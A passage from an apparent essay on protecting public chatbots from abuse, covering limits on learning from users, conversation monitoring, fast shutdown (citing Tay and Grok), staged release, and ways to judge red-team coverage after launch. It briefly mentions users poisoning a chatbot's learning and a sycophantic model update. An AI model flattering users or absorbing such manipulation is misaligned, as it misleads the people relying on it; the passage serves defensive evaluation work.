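The most direct defense is to limit what the chatbot learns from users. Besides capping what each account contributes, the company can ignore accounts less than a week old, or hold back posts on sensitive topics until somebody has checked them. These limits will make the chatbot improve more slowly.

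Monitoring can catch an attack in progress. Anthropic describes filters that check conversations as they happen and can change or stop a reply. The company also summarises each account's activity, which can reveal an influence campaign whose individual messages look harmless. Its description gives no figures for how much abuse gets through. Monitoring also needs some of the same knowledge as red teaming, because a filter will probably miss a coded insult it hasn't been trained to detect.

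Being able to switch off or restore the system quickly helps with almost any failure that unfolds in public. Tay sent about 6,000 tweets an hour, so if Microsoft had stopped it after two hours instead of 16, it would have sent about 84,000 fewer, though most of those were probably harmless. The shutdown has to cover every version of the product. In July 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, Grok's account on X was frozen on a Tuesday evening, but people could still use the chatbot privately. A company should time a practice shutdown before launch.

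Staged release limits the number of people a failure can reach, but it may falsely reassure a company about hostile groups. If 500 of a product's million eventual users are trolls, a random first group of 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of including none of them. The company can partly correct for this by inviting insiders into the first group.

No experiment has compared these defences with a larger red team at the same cost. A reasonable rule is to base the choice on whether the company can undo the harm. If it can, for example by deleting an offensive post and restoring an older model, it should fund limits and a fast shutdown first. Harm it can't undo, such as instructions for a poison, a leaked medical record or advice that someone has already acted on, justifies more testing before release, with insiders only where the scenarios call for them. Sinha and colleagues point out that many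 of the best-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, so testing alone won't be enough even for irreversible harm.

### Signs of a badly chosen team

A high overlap between two panels can mean that the company hired the same kind of person twice. Suppose each panel finds 20 failures, and 18 are on both lists. Capture-recapture then gives an estimated total of about 22, which is also the number the panels found between them, so their estimated coverage is almost 100 percent. In the first month after release, users report ten confirmed failures, only four of which were on either list. The panels had therefore found only 40 percent of the failures that users reported, and the company should recruit a different kind of tester next.

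Another bad sign is that every confirmed failure was already on the list of scenarios. The testers may have treated the list as instructions, or the people who wrote it may have chosen testers who think as they do. The company should count how many findings weren't on anyone's list, and how many came only from insiders. If insiders add nothing over several rounds, they may know the wrong group of adversaries, or the company may be giving them tasks that don't let them use what they know.

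The reporting form can also keep surprises from being recorded. A form with fields only for a prompt, a harmful reply and a severity score has no place for a vague concern like the one OpenAI's testers had about the sycophantic update.

Incidents after release provide the most useful evidence about the choice of team, provided that the company sorts them by cause:

- If no scenario covered the incident, the groups that wrote the list lacked some knowledge or drew the map too narrowly.
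- If a scenario covered it but nobody tested it, the company set the wrong priorities or had too few testers.
- If testers tried the scenario and missed the failure, they may have lacked skill, time or a realistic copy of the system.
- If they reported it and the company released the product anyway, new testers won't help.

A run of incidents in the first category is the strongest reason to look for people with different inside knowledge. A month without incidents is harder to interpret, because the hostile group may not have noticed the product yet.
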